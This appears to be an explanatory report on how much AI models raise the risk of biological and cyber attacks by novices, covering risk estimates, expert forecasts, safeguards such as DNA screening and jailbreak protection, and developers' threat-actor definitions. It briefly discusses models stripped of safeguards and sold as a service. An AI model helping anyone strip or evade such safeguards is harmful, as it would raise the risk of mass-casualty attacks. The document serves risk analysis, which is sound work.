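The description of an ideal terrorist technology combines advantages that belong to different models. A small model stripped of its safeguards is cheap and simple to run, but much weaker than the largest ones. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that an individual can't run a model as large as Kimi K3 at home, but replies that this obstacle disappears once somebody hosts a stripped copy and sells access. That is a fair reply, though a terrorist who used such a service would have to trust its operator.

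The sceptics' evidence is mostly about what terrorists have done so far, and AI has changed faster than terrorists' habits. Their forecasts are also less reassuring about catastrophe than about ordinary attacks. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects terrorists to rely on commercial and open-source models, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Hudson Institute similarly finds that AI only moderately worsens the more likely uses, such as propaganda and planning, but that it makes the worst cases, which matter most for catastrophic risk, more severe.

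Glazzard and colleagues add that spending time on imagined disasters leaves less for other threats, and that AI-assisted hacking by states and criminals may be both more likely and more damaging than AI-assisted terrorism. This is a good reason to compare the risks, which requires estimates of their size.

### Biology: when novices would outweigh specialists

Righetti made the most detailed attempt to put real estimates into the sum, covering attacks with an infectious virus by one to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti estimates how many people have the money to try, how many of them could make a known virus in a laboratory, how many of those could also get the materials, avoid the police and release it, and how many would want to. Righetti also estimates that a release has about a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths,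 and that such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

In the main AI scenario, a model raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The table shows Righetti's central estimates without and with this help. The last two rows are products of these estimates.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
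|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Could also manage the rest of the attack | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million who could | 0.3 | 0.03, rising to 0.06 | 0.01, rising to 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.006, rising to 0.012 | 0.0016, rising to 0.034 | 0.0005, rising to 0.010 |
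| Share of all attacks | 74%, falling to 21% | 19%, rising to 60% | 6%, rising to 18% |

Without AI, the biologists account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks, although the other two groups outnumber them by more than 1,400 to one. With AI, people without a doctorate account for nearly four-fifths of them. The numbers argument therefore holds only in the AI scenario, as in the invented example. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

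The switch happens because AI multiplies the graduates' success in the laboratory by 11 and the biologists' by only two. Righetti also assumes that easier success would tempt twice as many non-biologists to try, but this matters less. Without that assumption, people with no doctorate would still account for about 65% of attacks.

So the result depends mainly on the ten-point gain in the laboratory, and novices in Active Site's trial came nowhere near that with models from mid-2025. Real attackers may also give up sooner than the trial's participants, since they can choose an easier weapon. Righetti estimates from terrorist cases and surveys that roughly half of those still working on such a plot drop out each time the effort required doubles. Of the people willing to spend a month on it, 32% would spend three months and only 8% a year. An AI model would therefore add little to the risk unless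 novices could succeed with it within a few months.

The estimates are also very uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to nearly 13%. The hardest number to estimate is how many people would want to cause an epidemic, which Righetti infers from rare events such as past attempts at biological terrorism and plots to assassinate American presidents. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the estimates. Their median estimates of the yearly risk were somewhat lower, at 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it, but they had seen Righetti's figures before giving their own, so their answers are not independent support.

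The comparison also leaves out states and larger groups, so it shows only that untrained individuals could become more dangerous than trained ones, not than a government programme or a group like Aum Shinrikyo. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on biological weapons, and no number of novices could match what it built. But governments seldom release such weapons, because an epidemic would also reach their own people.

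### What experts expect safeguards to do

In a broader survey, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028, whoever was responsible. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the study.

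Most participants didn't expect that to happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would mean the risk is already about five times the baseline. But they answered before anyone had tested such models on novices in a laboratory. After Active Site's results, most participants in a later exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together.

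The experts also considered a world where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median forecast rose to 1.25%, about four times the baseline. They evidently think novices matter, since the scenario changes what non-experts can do. They also seem to think that most people who could make a virus would never use it or would fail at a later step. Otherwise their forecast would have risen far more.

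With safeguards, the forecast fell back to 0.4%. These would require developers of the most advanced models to keep their weights closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, and synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. As of December 2026, the closed-weights condition clearly isn't met, and new rules couldn't recall the strong open models that people have already downloaded.

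DNA screening works whichever model a person has used. It should also stop novices more often than specialists because, as Righetti points out, a biologist can give a more believable reason for an order. Some suppliers still don't screen, so screening is weaker in practice than the experts were asked to imagine. But it is the more dependable of the two measures, because it covers a step that a downloaded model can't perform.

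### Hacking: many small crimes

A biological virus can spread far beyond the reach of the person who released it. Most cyberattacks can't spread this way, so their damage depends more on the target and how far the attacker gets into it. Self-spreading programs are the main exception. The costliest so far, NotPetya, did billions of dollars of damage in 2017, and Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for it.

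In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), Britain's NCSC rated how much AI would help each kind of attacker. On its scale, "uplift" is higher than "moderate uplift".

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunists and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
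| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

AI was expected to help novices most at the start of an attack and not at all in moving from one machine to the next, which is how an intruder turns one stolen password into control of a whole organisation. That would lead to more break-ins without making novices capable of a catastrophe. In May 2025, the NCSC still thought that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 and that only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI.

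The ratings are now out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro can move through a simulated company network by itself, so a novice with access to it gets help at the stage where the agency expected none. Even so, "significant uplift, from a low base" can leave a novice far below the level a major attack requires.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. In their models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine, but did not consistently help low-skill attackers more than high-skill ones, or the reverse.

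Murray and colleagues assigned attacks on critical infrastructure to operations at the level of leading state institutions and excluded attacks by hobby hackers as unrealistic. They therefore assumed that novices contribute nothing to the worst attacks. Their estimates are also tentative. Nine human experts provided estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, and language models playing the part of experts provided the rest. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

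Anterola and colleagues calculate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to the global cost of cybercrime, starting from an estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. In their calculation, AI increases the number of attacks and makes each attempt by low- and middle-tier attackers more likely to succeed. Public API access has an exposure of 1, vetted access has less, and open weights can have more.

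To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, access would have to fall to about 1.5% of what a public interface allows, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion in harm a year. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs as illustrations, so the figure is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as an estimate of the risk.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely. The $1 billion comparison comes from a Californian law that, as the researchers acknowledge, counts damage from a single incident, whereas their total adds up a year of separate crimes. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,300 each. At that average, it would take about 52,000 complaints to reach $1 billion. Low-skill offenders can therefore greatly increase the cost of cybercrime without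 adding much to the risk of a disaster.

This could change as open models become able to finish harder attacks alone. A novice's chance of crippling a hospital or a water company would then depend less on the novice's skill than on the model and the target's defences. The UK AI Security Institute expects open models to break into its hardest test network during 2027. If real infrastructure is no harder to break into than that network, it will no longer be reasonable to leave hobbyists out of the worst scenarios.

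### The actors that AI companies worry about

AI companies' own safety policies draw a similar line between biology and hacking. Zhang collected the descriptions of threat actors in the policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Eight of them describe an actor in some detail:

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge |
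| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; expert-backed teams | None named |
| G42 | Someone with introductory biology | A "determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Magic | Non-experts and experts | Experts; a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced expert groups | No actor, but work that would take expert teams a month or more |
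| Microsoft | People with a science or engineering education; experts with doctorates | Low-skilled people; well-resourced experts |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; experts | People acting alone; professional hackers |

For biological and chemical weapons, seven of the eight policies in the table mention people with little training or few resources. For hacking, only Microsoft's policy explicitly mentions low-skilled people. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia name no actor in either field, and xAI names terrorists at most. The difference between the two fields fits the estimates above, in which novices could come to account for most of the risk of an epidemic but mostly add to the number of ordinary cybercrimes. This is weak confirmation, though, because the companies rely on much the same research and seldom define terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced".

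Google DeepMind adds that the people its models would help most with such weapons probably couldn't steal those models. They wouldn't need to steal an open model of similar ability. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published which actors they worry about, although they can do the least about those actors after release.
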